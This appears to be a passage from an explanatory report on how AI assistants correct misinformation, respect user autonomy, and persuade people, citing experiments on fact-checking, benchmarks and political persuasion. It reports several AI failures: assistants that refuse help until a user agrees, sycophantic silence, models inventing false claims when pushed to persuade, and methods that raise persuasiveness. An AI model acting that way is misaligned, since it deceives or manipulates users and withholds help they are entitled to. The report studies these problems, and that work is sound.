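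### How users respond to a wrong answer

A mistaken correction does harm only if people believe it, and they often do. DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with ChatGPT's fact-checks and some without. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points.

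ChatGPT 3.5's main problem was that it judged only 21 of the 40 headlines correctly and was unsure about 15. In experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with search was right far more often and helped people on average. The 705 participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after consulting a chatbot. When the chatbot labelled headlines correctly, trust in true ones rose by about 1 point and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8.

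But wrong verdicts were persuasive too. Trust in true headlines fell by about 1 point when the chatbot called them false, so a mistaken correction did about as much harm as an accurate verdict did good. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from rating the same headline twice. Rating twice can't easily explain why ratings rose after one verdict and fell after another.

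Expressing uncertainty doesn't reliably keep people from being misled. In the study by DeVerna et al., belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure, although this result rests on only two headlines. In the study by He et al., an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment and slightly raised it in the other. People seem to read a vague "unsure" as a hint that the headline is true or that it is false.

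Saying what is uncertain and why may help. "I found no recall notice, but the regulator's page may not be up to date" gives the statin user more information than "I'm not certain". The caveat also needs to be easy to find. In Huo's test, Meta's chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and did not raise a doubt until the sixth paragraph.

In the Penn State experiment by Liao and Sundar, a chatty style made false health information more credible, partly by weakening people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants who had a button for checking the answer used it. The experiment varied how conversational the chatbot was but not how confident its wording was, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

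People may also get worse at spotting an assistant's mistakes if they rely on it for long. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over four weeks whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy by 21%, but their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3% by the fourth week. The study was small, and because everyone used the chatbot, boredom or harder items might explain some of the decline.

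### Correcting its own mistakes

An assistant that discovers it was wrong should tell the user directly. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, either Drew, a web page, or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

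| Who corrected Drew | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Trust in Drew afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The corrections reduced the false belief about equally well, but people trusted Drew more and rated its expertise higher when it corrected itself. When someone else exposed the error, some participants reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness, and one thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie.

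The study shows only that people trusted Drew more after self-correction than after outside correction. It doesn't show that Drew kept people's full trust after the mistake, because Sen and Lee did not measure trust before the error and every group saw a correction. The reported statistics imply that the analysis covered only about 102 people, or 34 in each group. Drew also made only one mistake in one short session, and an assistant that keeps correcting itself might soon seem unreliable.

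Some of the extra trust may also have been undeserved. One participant said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Drew was following a script. A real assistant that corrects itself in one conversation may repeat the error in the next, so an honest correction shouldn't imply that the underlying problem is fixed.

Drew also raised the error without any objection from the user, which makes self-correction quite different from giving way under pressure. If the assistant had wrongly denied the statin recall and then found the notice, it could write:

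> "I told you earlier that nobody had recalled your statin. I was wrong, and I should have checked first. The regulator's notice lists some batches of your brand. Could you please compare the batch number on your box with the notice, and call your pharmacist today to ask what to take in the meantime?"

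## Which claims should an assistant correct, and which decisions belong to the user?

An assistant that has its facts right can still correct people too often, or correct them about things that aren't matters of fact. The statin user's first message contained a false claim and a personal decision, which were fairly easy to tell apart. Other messages are harder to separate this way, and some contain nothing to correct.

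### Sorting what users say

| Kind of statement | Example | What respect for autonomy asks |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | "Statins do more harm than good after a heart attack." | Say that this is false, and give evidence the user can check |
| Contested empirical question | "Social media is the main reason more teenagers are depressed." | Explain what researchers agree and disagree about |
| Value judgement | "A slightly longer life isn't worth aching legs." | Supply relevant facts, and leave the weighing to the user |
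| Faith or identity | "God will decide when I die." | Leave the belief alone unless the user wants to discuss it |
| Fiction | "In my novel, a drug company hides that statins are poison." | Help with the story |
| Personal decision | "I'm going to stop taking my statin." | Make sure the user has the facts that matter, then help |

Many statements belong in more than one row. "God will protect my heart, so I don't need tablets" combines a belief about God with a prediction about heart attacks. An assistant can explain how much statins lower the risk without commenting on the religious belief. A user may also reject statins because they think half of all patients get aching legs. The assistant should say that the drug causes far fewer cases than that. If the user still thinks the risk of aches outweighs the benefit, the assistant has no false claim to correct.

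*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) argues that beliefs about morality, family or career need particular care because they shape who a person is. Galley sees nothing wrong with taking a botanist's word about plants, but thinks that people who simply adopt someone else's view on these personal matters give up some authorship of their lives. Debunking dialogues can shift beliefs tied to identity, but that is no reason for an assistant to start one with a user who only mentioned their faith.

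People also explore false ideas without believing them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to explore flat-Earth theory, and notes that users may find added context pedantic. Careful wording can avoid most of this problem. An assistant that writes "flat-Earthers explain sunsets by saying that..." can answer a question about sunsets without endorsing the theory or stopping to refute it.

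Assistants don't reliably respect users' values. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with simulated users who held an odd value, such as caring a lot about palindromes, and had to choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. The models averaged 42.1% on a scale that rewards accepting the user's value and penalises steering them towards the benefit. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but did worst on this test, at 25.1%. The values were deliberately strange, so assistants may do better with more familiar ones, such as preferring comfort to a longer life.

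### Rent control and trade deficits

People also disagree about which facts are settled. In their experiment on perceived bias, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked people to choose one statement from each of several pairs about the economy. They counted someone as holding a misconception if the person chose the statement that most academic economists reject and agreed with it at least moderately. Of the 2,414 people they first surveyed, 93% held at least one of six misconceptions.

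One pair of statements was about whether laws that limit rent increases have a positive or negative impact on "the amount and quality of affordable housing". That is an empirical question, and economists' views on it deserve a lot of weight. But neither statement fits the view that rent control keeps existing flats affordable but discourages new building. The answer also doesn't settle whether rent control is a good policy. A tenant could accept that it reduces the supply of housing and still support it because they care more about people being able to stay in their homes.

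The statements about trade deficits are even harder to classify. The supposed misconception was that deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave. The alternative was that they "aren't automatically bad", since they can mean lower prices and more investment. Both could be true, for example if imports make furniture cheaper for everyone but also close a furniture factory. Calling that result "bad" also involves a judgement about whose gains and losses matter most.

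DiGiuseppe and Robison used the views of "orthodox" academic economists as their standard and left GPT-4.1 to infer them. This was reasonable in an experiment about bias, but an everyday assistant that treated all six beliefs as plain errors would tell nearly everyone they were wrong, sometimes about a matter of values. If a user says that trade deficits are bad, an assistant would do better to say that most economists don't think a deficit makes a country poorer by itself, that imports can still eliminate jobs in particular towns, and that people weigh these effects differently.

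### Can offering reasons be disrespectful?

An assistant may be unsure whether to correct a clearly false claim when the user hasn't asked. Rational persuasion means persuading people with reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can be paternalistic, meaning that it intrudes on someone's agency for their own good, even though it seems like the most respectful way to change a mind.

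In Tsai's main example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a philosophy PhD. Her father, Peter, worries that she will choose badly, so that same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement data and much else to steer her towards law. He isn't open to her changing his mind. Even if everything he tells her is true, Tsai thinks Peter treats her paternalistically, because he distrusts her ability to gather and weigh the evidence, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes before she can think the matter through herself.

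This is a strong argument against lecturing the statin user. A language model may not literally distrust anyone, but a lecture can still convey distrust and leave less room for the user's own thinking. The argument is weaker against a short correction, because Claire had hardly begun to decide, whereas the statin user has already reached a conclusion, stated it as proven, and is about to act on it.

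In his later work *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that friends and partners may sometimes interfere where strangers may not, partly because of their shared history and mutual trust. An assistant usually has no such relationship with the user, so it has less standing to press them than their spouse does, which is a further reason for restraint. Tsai also notes the difference between an official saying that Americans should save more and an in-law saying that you should. That is another reason to word a correction as a statement about statins rather than about the user.

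Staying silent can also be disrespectful. Galley gives the example of David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress named Rebecca in a diner. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the science is fake. David would happily show his audience the evidence, but he says nothing to Rebecca because he thinks she couldn't follow it. Galley considers this silence paternalistic and thinks David should treat her belief as a mistake that good evidence might correct.

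Galley also argues that Peter's conduct was objectionable because of how he gave his reasons. He could have pointed out one article that Claire might have missed, told her the choice was hers, and listened to her reply. Galley accepts that some reasons to stay silent are good, such as not knowing enough about the subject or seeing that Rebecca has six tables to serve. By this reasoning, an assistant shouldn't withhold the trial figures on the assumption that people who distrust statins never listen. But if it stays silent because users reward agreement, the problem is sycophancy, and the objection has to rest on the user's need for accurate information.

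*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's view that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This matters most once the user has heard the correction. If they reply, "I've seen those figures, please just write the message," arguing again would be unwelcome, however politely the assistant did it. The assistant can drop the subject without conceding the point, as long as it doesn't pretend to agree.

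Accurate reasons can wrong people in another way. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, point out that persuasion can lead people into mistakes even when what they are told is true, for instance by making a weak reason look strong. An assistant could do this by describing only the benefits of statins.

### Interfering with inquiry for people's own good

Some philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, which goes beyond offering reasons. It means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs or understanding. *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* describes the central example in Alvin Goldman's 1991 paper on the subject, in which a judge keeps certain evidence from jurors. Courts may do this because jurors would give the evidence too much weight.

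Goldman's definition covers only withholding evidence, as Jackson notes in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, so it doesn't apply to a correction, which adds evidence. A closer parallel would be an assistant that hides the risk of serious muscle damage because it expects the statin user to overestimate it. This is harder to justify than a judge keeping evidence from jurors, because jurors decide someone else's case under public rules and the lawyers on both sides know what the judge excluded. The statin user is deciding about their own body and wouldn't know that anything was missing. They might also ignore muscle pain that they should see a doctor about.

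In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends interference more broadly. He argues that people overestimate their own reliability, so they often don't seek or accept the help they need, and that interfering without asking them is sometimes the only remedy. This supports correcting the statin user without being asked, since someone who is sure of a false claim is unlikely to ask whether it is true. But an assistant can be overconfident too, so the same argument gives users reason to want outside checks on the assistant.

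Another difficulty is explaining why better beliefs are good for the person. *Knowing and Not‐knowing For Your Own Good* argues that if they are good because they improve the person's life, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. Hiding a side effect to keep someone on a statin would then be no easier to defend than slipping the tablet into their food.

The best argument for correcting users unasked is that it helps them achieve their own aims. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) observes that people need to know what they are doing to act successfully on their preferences. If the statin user wants to avoid another heart attack but stops the drug because of a false belief, their choice works against that aim. An assistant that stays silent doesn't help them choose well, even though it leaves them free to choose.

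This argument can go too far, because people's ignorance has long been used as an excuse to take decisions away from them. In the statin example, the assistant that lectured the user did this by refusing to help. The user's need for true information justifies telling them the trial results, but not frightening them or withholding help until they agree.

### When to correct someone who hasn't asked

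A correction intrudes less and helps more when the false claim affects what the user is trying to do. If someone asks for a packing list for Beijing and mentions that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the assistant doesn't need to correct them. But if they mention that they are leaving their heart tablets at home because statins are useless, it should. The stakes are high enough to justify an interruption, though one or two sentences would be enough.

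Possible harm to others strengthens the case for correction. Tsai's objection is to interfering with people for their own good, so it is much weaker when a user wants to share the claim with a heart patients' support group, because the other patients haven't chosen to take that risk.

The assistant also needs strong evidence to correct a claim, especially when it raises the subject itself. With weaker evidence, it can ask a question or describe the disagreement. If the user has already considered and rejected the correction, the assistant should normally repeat it only when it has something new to add or someone else could get hurt.

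Assistants seem to leave too many false claims uncorrected. In another part of their benchmark, Sturgeon and colleagues gave models 500 paragraphs full of information, each with one false claim and no explicit request. The average score for correcting the error was 39.6%. xAI's models did best, at 50.6%. Models from every other developer typically neither mentioned the error nor repeated it.

These scores don't measure how many corrections users needed. The benchmark rewards correcting every error, however trivial, so a model could score lower for tactfully letting one pass. A language model graded the responses by deducting points for specific faults, so 39.6% is not the share of errors the models corrected. Still, the pattern suggests that testers who check only whether a model repeats falsehoods will miss many cases where it unhelpfully says nothing about them.

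The benchmark also tested whether models leave important decisions to users when users ask the model to decide and say they will act on its answer. The average score was 39.2%, with Anthropic's models at 59.5% and xAI's at 17.8%. Models typically expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action anyway. So a developer whose models are relatively good at correcting facts can do badly at leaving decisions to users.

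An assistant can still respect users' autonomy while making recommendations. Someone who asks for advice is exercising their autonomy, and a doctor who only ever said "it's up to you" would be little use. If the statin user asked what to do, the assistant could tie its recommendation to their priorities. It could say that the evidence favours staying on the drug for someone who mainly wants to avoid another heart attack, and that bad side effects would be a reason to discuss alternatives.

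### Helping with a task that rests on a false premise

Correcting a claim is harder when the user assumes it's true while asking for help with something else. The assistant first has to work out how much the task depends on the claim. The message to the doctor doesn't depend on it, because the user wants to discuss stopping the drug. The assistant can draft a message that explains the user's worry without stating that statins do more harm than good.

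Other tasks depend on the false premise, so correcting it is part of the answer. If the user asks which supplement prevents heart attacks as well as a statin does, "since statins don't work", the assistant has to explain that statins do work and that it knows of no supplement with comparable evidence.

An assistant should correct a false claim explicitly when the stakes are high, even though rewriting the request without mentioning the problem would avoid an argument. Under the grading instructions for one test in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reply passes if it corrects a false assumption, rejects it, or reframes the question appropriately, even implicitly. That is a sensible way to tell whether a model went along with the assumption, but a user could read a tactfully reframed answer and go on believing the claim.

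The user may also hear the correction and still want the message to say that the risks outweigh the benefits. The assistant could suggest, "For me, the risks outweigh the benefits." This turns a false claim about the trials into a statement of the user's own priorities, which may well be true. If they insist on the original wording, drafting it does limited harm, because the doctor can spot the error and discuss it. But the assistant should decline to present the claim as fact in a leaflet for other patients. It could still help with a leaflet about side effects and how to raise them with a doctor.

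A draft can also misrepresent the person who sends it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who values a forest but is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, they have acted against their own values despite understanding the facts. The blank in the suggested statin message, "My main worry is ___", guards against this because the user has to fill in the worry.

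### Relying on assistants for judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of three such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025: potential to distort a user's beliefs, users handing over moral judgements, and users handing over decisions that depended on their values. The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. With moderate cases included, the rate for all three problems combined was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% in those about health, but under 1% in those about software development.

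These rates measure potential harm, and most of the conversations may have caused none. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a validation test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The two may still have often disagreed about whether a case was mild or moderate. But some users later regretted messages that the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so user ratings alone are unlikely to discourage the problem.

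Relying on an assistant isn't harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues compare it with losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which needn't leave anyone worse off. It becomes a concern when people stop using judgement they still need. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent users described relying on chatbots to learn, make decisions and even calm down. These self-reports can't show that chatbots weakened anyone's judgement.

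Experiments provide some evidence that relying on AI can change how people judge what they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A possible explanation, from *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a fluent answer can make people feel they know something without having judged it themselves. That could also help explain why people in the study by Rani and colleagues became worse at judging news on their own.

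Widespread reliance on a few models could also make groups worse at catching errors, even if each person becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one model that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises to 90%, but the majority's falls to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the model is. If only 20 of them defer to the model and the rest still judge independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

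Real voters share newspapers and prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent and the loss would probably be smaller. The example also matters more for public questions than private ones. The statin user doesn't need to reach an independent view of the trials for society's sake, and would usually do better to rely on good medical advice.

An assistant can still make it easier for people to notice its mistakes by giving reasons along with its conclusions. Galley borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sarah McGrath between evidence that only indicates that something is true and evidence that also shows why. If the assistant says that statins are worth taking and explains what the trials found, the user can ask their doctor whether those results apply to them, instead of having to trust the assistant.

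## How persuasive are language models, and what makes them so?

Facts and reasons help people check what an assistant tells them, but they also make a language model persuasive when someone instructs it to take a side. The largest test of this so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from UK adults.

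Participants first rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The model then had between two and ten turns to argue for the position, and participants rated it again afterwards. The measured effect was the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

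Across all the versions the researchers tried, the average effect was 9.4 points. For particular changes, the table shows the effect without the change and how much the change added.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
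| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open Llama models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (leading companies' models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

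Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The effects they report in points give 48% for GPT-4o, not 41%, but either way, talking to a model moved people considerably more than reading one message from it.

### Size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. But each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so increasing size alone quickly becomes an inefficient way to make models more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion using messages written by 24 models.

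Among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed between the two versions, so outsiders can't tell which part of the post-training made the newer one more persuasive.

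The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot, and a large company's safeguards wouldn't stop it. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

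Personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, although many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting personal data. The methods ranged from telling the model what a participant thought and why to training it with details such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. One likely reason is that people reveal a lot during the conversation, so a model can respond to their concerns without being given personal data beforehand.

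### Counting claims

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out their views before arguing. The "information" prompt, an instruction to present facts and evidence, had the largest effect, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views were both less effective than the basic instruction.

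To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. In an argument for free school meals, "Finland has provided them since the 1940s" would count, but "no child should learn on an empty stomach" would not. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

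Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when given the information prompt and fewer than 10 under other prompts. At 0.30 points each, 15 more claims would correspond to a gain of about 4.5 points. Differences in information density could account for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the versions tested, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

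The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they can be confident that the information prompt increased persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the increase, because a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or organise its argument better. The estimate of 0.30 points comes from comparing prompts, and the researchers didn't randomly vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

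Still, the result fits the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where debunking dialogues lost most of their effect when the model could not use evidence. It fits less well with the finding that shorter replies, with a third fewer claims, debunked conspiracy theories just as effectively. This may be because one good answer can address a believer's main reason, whereas someone deciding about housing policy may not have one main reason.

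### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes more claims also tends to get a larger share of them wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims in the Levers study as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. But the information prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

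Hackenburg and colleagues also studied how much a model can persuade people when someone uses every available method to make it persuasive. They predicted which combinations of model, prompt and training would work best, then measured their effect in conversations they had not used to make the prediction.

| | Average version | Most persuasive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
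| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The share of inaccurate claims nearly doubled and the model made four times as many claims, so people heard roughly seven times as many inaccurate ones.

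The false claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that he suspects a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and makes some up.

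The researchers tested this by telling Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A stronger reason to believe Rand is that, across all the versions, among models that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive.

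A false claim may persuade about as well as a true one. In later experiments with newer models, which also compared AI with human experts, participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. Lying deliberately therefore gains a persuader little, but one who doesn't care about accuracy also has little reason to stop a model from inventing things.

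### Elections in three countries

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies, particularly late in a campaign. Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature*. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

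Waldron reports a study of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the US presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

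The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters there already knew a lot about both candidates, especially Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research on human campaigns, which found that information about a candidate is more persuasive when voters know less about that candidate. But the three elections differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

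The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. This supports the conclusions of the Levers study, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that a model barred from using facts may simply argue badly. For example, a chatbot that can't describe a candidate's tax plan when asked will seem evasive as well as uninformative.

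The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than chatbots supporting left-leaning ones. Groups of ordinary people, balanced by party, agreed. The models may have learned this difference from their training data, because social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information, on average, than users on the left.

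### Campaign advertisements and newer models

The effect on Trump voters was about four times that of television and online advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Waldron. But the effects of the advertisements were measured in different experiments with different people. In 2025, Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in two experiments with seven models and 19,145 participants.

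In the first experiment, participants assigned to the topic of immigration talked to a chatbot, watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, or watched something unrelated. Both the chatbot and the advocate argued that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people supporting this by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

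The researchers had planned the same comparison for arguments against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They instead estimated the video's effect by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment to fit the new participants. The estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is less reliable than the one on immigration.

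The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video, so some of their advantage may come from the length of the exchange. That matters for judging whether AI argues better than people, but less for judging whether a chatbot could be a more powerful campaign tool than an advertisement.

The second experiment tested newer models, on both sides of each issue. This time every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

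| Model | Increase in people taking the model's side (percentage points) | With a plain instruction to persuade | With the information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both immigration and the minimum wage, but the experiment covered only those two issues, and the overall estimates have wide margins of error.

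The information prompt didn't help overall, even though Chen and colleagues copied it word for word from the Levers study. It made GPT-5 much less persuasive, as it had GPT-4.1 in the first experiment. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but their gains in the first experiment were less than one percentage point.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted most when the chatbot suggested something to do, such as calling a state representative, and GPT-5 did this especially often when given only the plain instruction. Shifts were not clearly larger or smaller when the chatbot cited sources and numbers, and they were smaller when it challenged the person's position. But the ratings can't show whether the strategies caused these differences, since a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already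 started to agree, or argue harder because they haven't.

Newer models may also provide plenty of facts without being told to, in which case asking for more would add little. That could explain why the information prompt didn't help overall, but not why it made the GPT models less persuasive. Even if evidence is persuasive in general, the prompt doesn't work reliably for every model.

### Against skilled people

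*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with human persuaders, and it includes newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. People discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The most persuasive humans could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

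| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
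| AI models | The information prompt | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. After using it, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

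The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write and how fast. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plausible range −1.7 to 1.6).

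This is stronger evidence that information density contributes to persuasion than the earlier comparison of prompts, because the same models became less persuasive when they had less room for facts. People also said they learned less from the limited AI and found its arguments weaker, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. But the limits changed the length, speed and content of the replies at once, and a slow reply might be less persuasive partly because it gives people time to think of objections.

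The rules may also have made the humans less persuasive. The humans couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner might. They were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A text from a friend or a family doctor could easily be more persuasive than one from either a debater or a chatbot, and a face-to-face conversation could favour humans in other ways.

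### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Campaigns usually want people to vote, donate or sign something, and changing their opinions doesn't always achieve that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to persuade 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and gave their name and email address. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

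The versions that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did.

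The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the methods that worked best in the Levers study may not be the best ways to get people to act. Someone who already supports a petition needs a reason to sign it now more than they need another fact about the issue.

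AI also increased charitable donations more than professional canvassers did. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7p more than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more than the control group. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years, though canvassers mostly work in person.

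People give up very little when they sign their name or give a few pence, so none of this shows that a chatbot could change someone's vote. The election experiments measured attitudes and voting intentions, and people may not act weeks later on an intention they report right after a conversation.

### How much would last, and reach voters?

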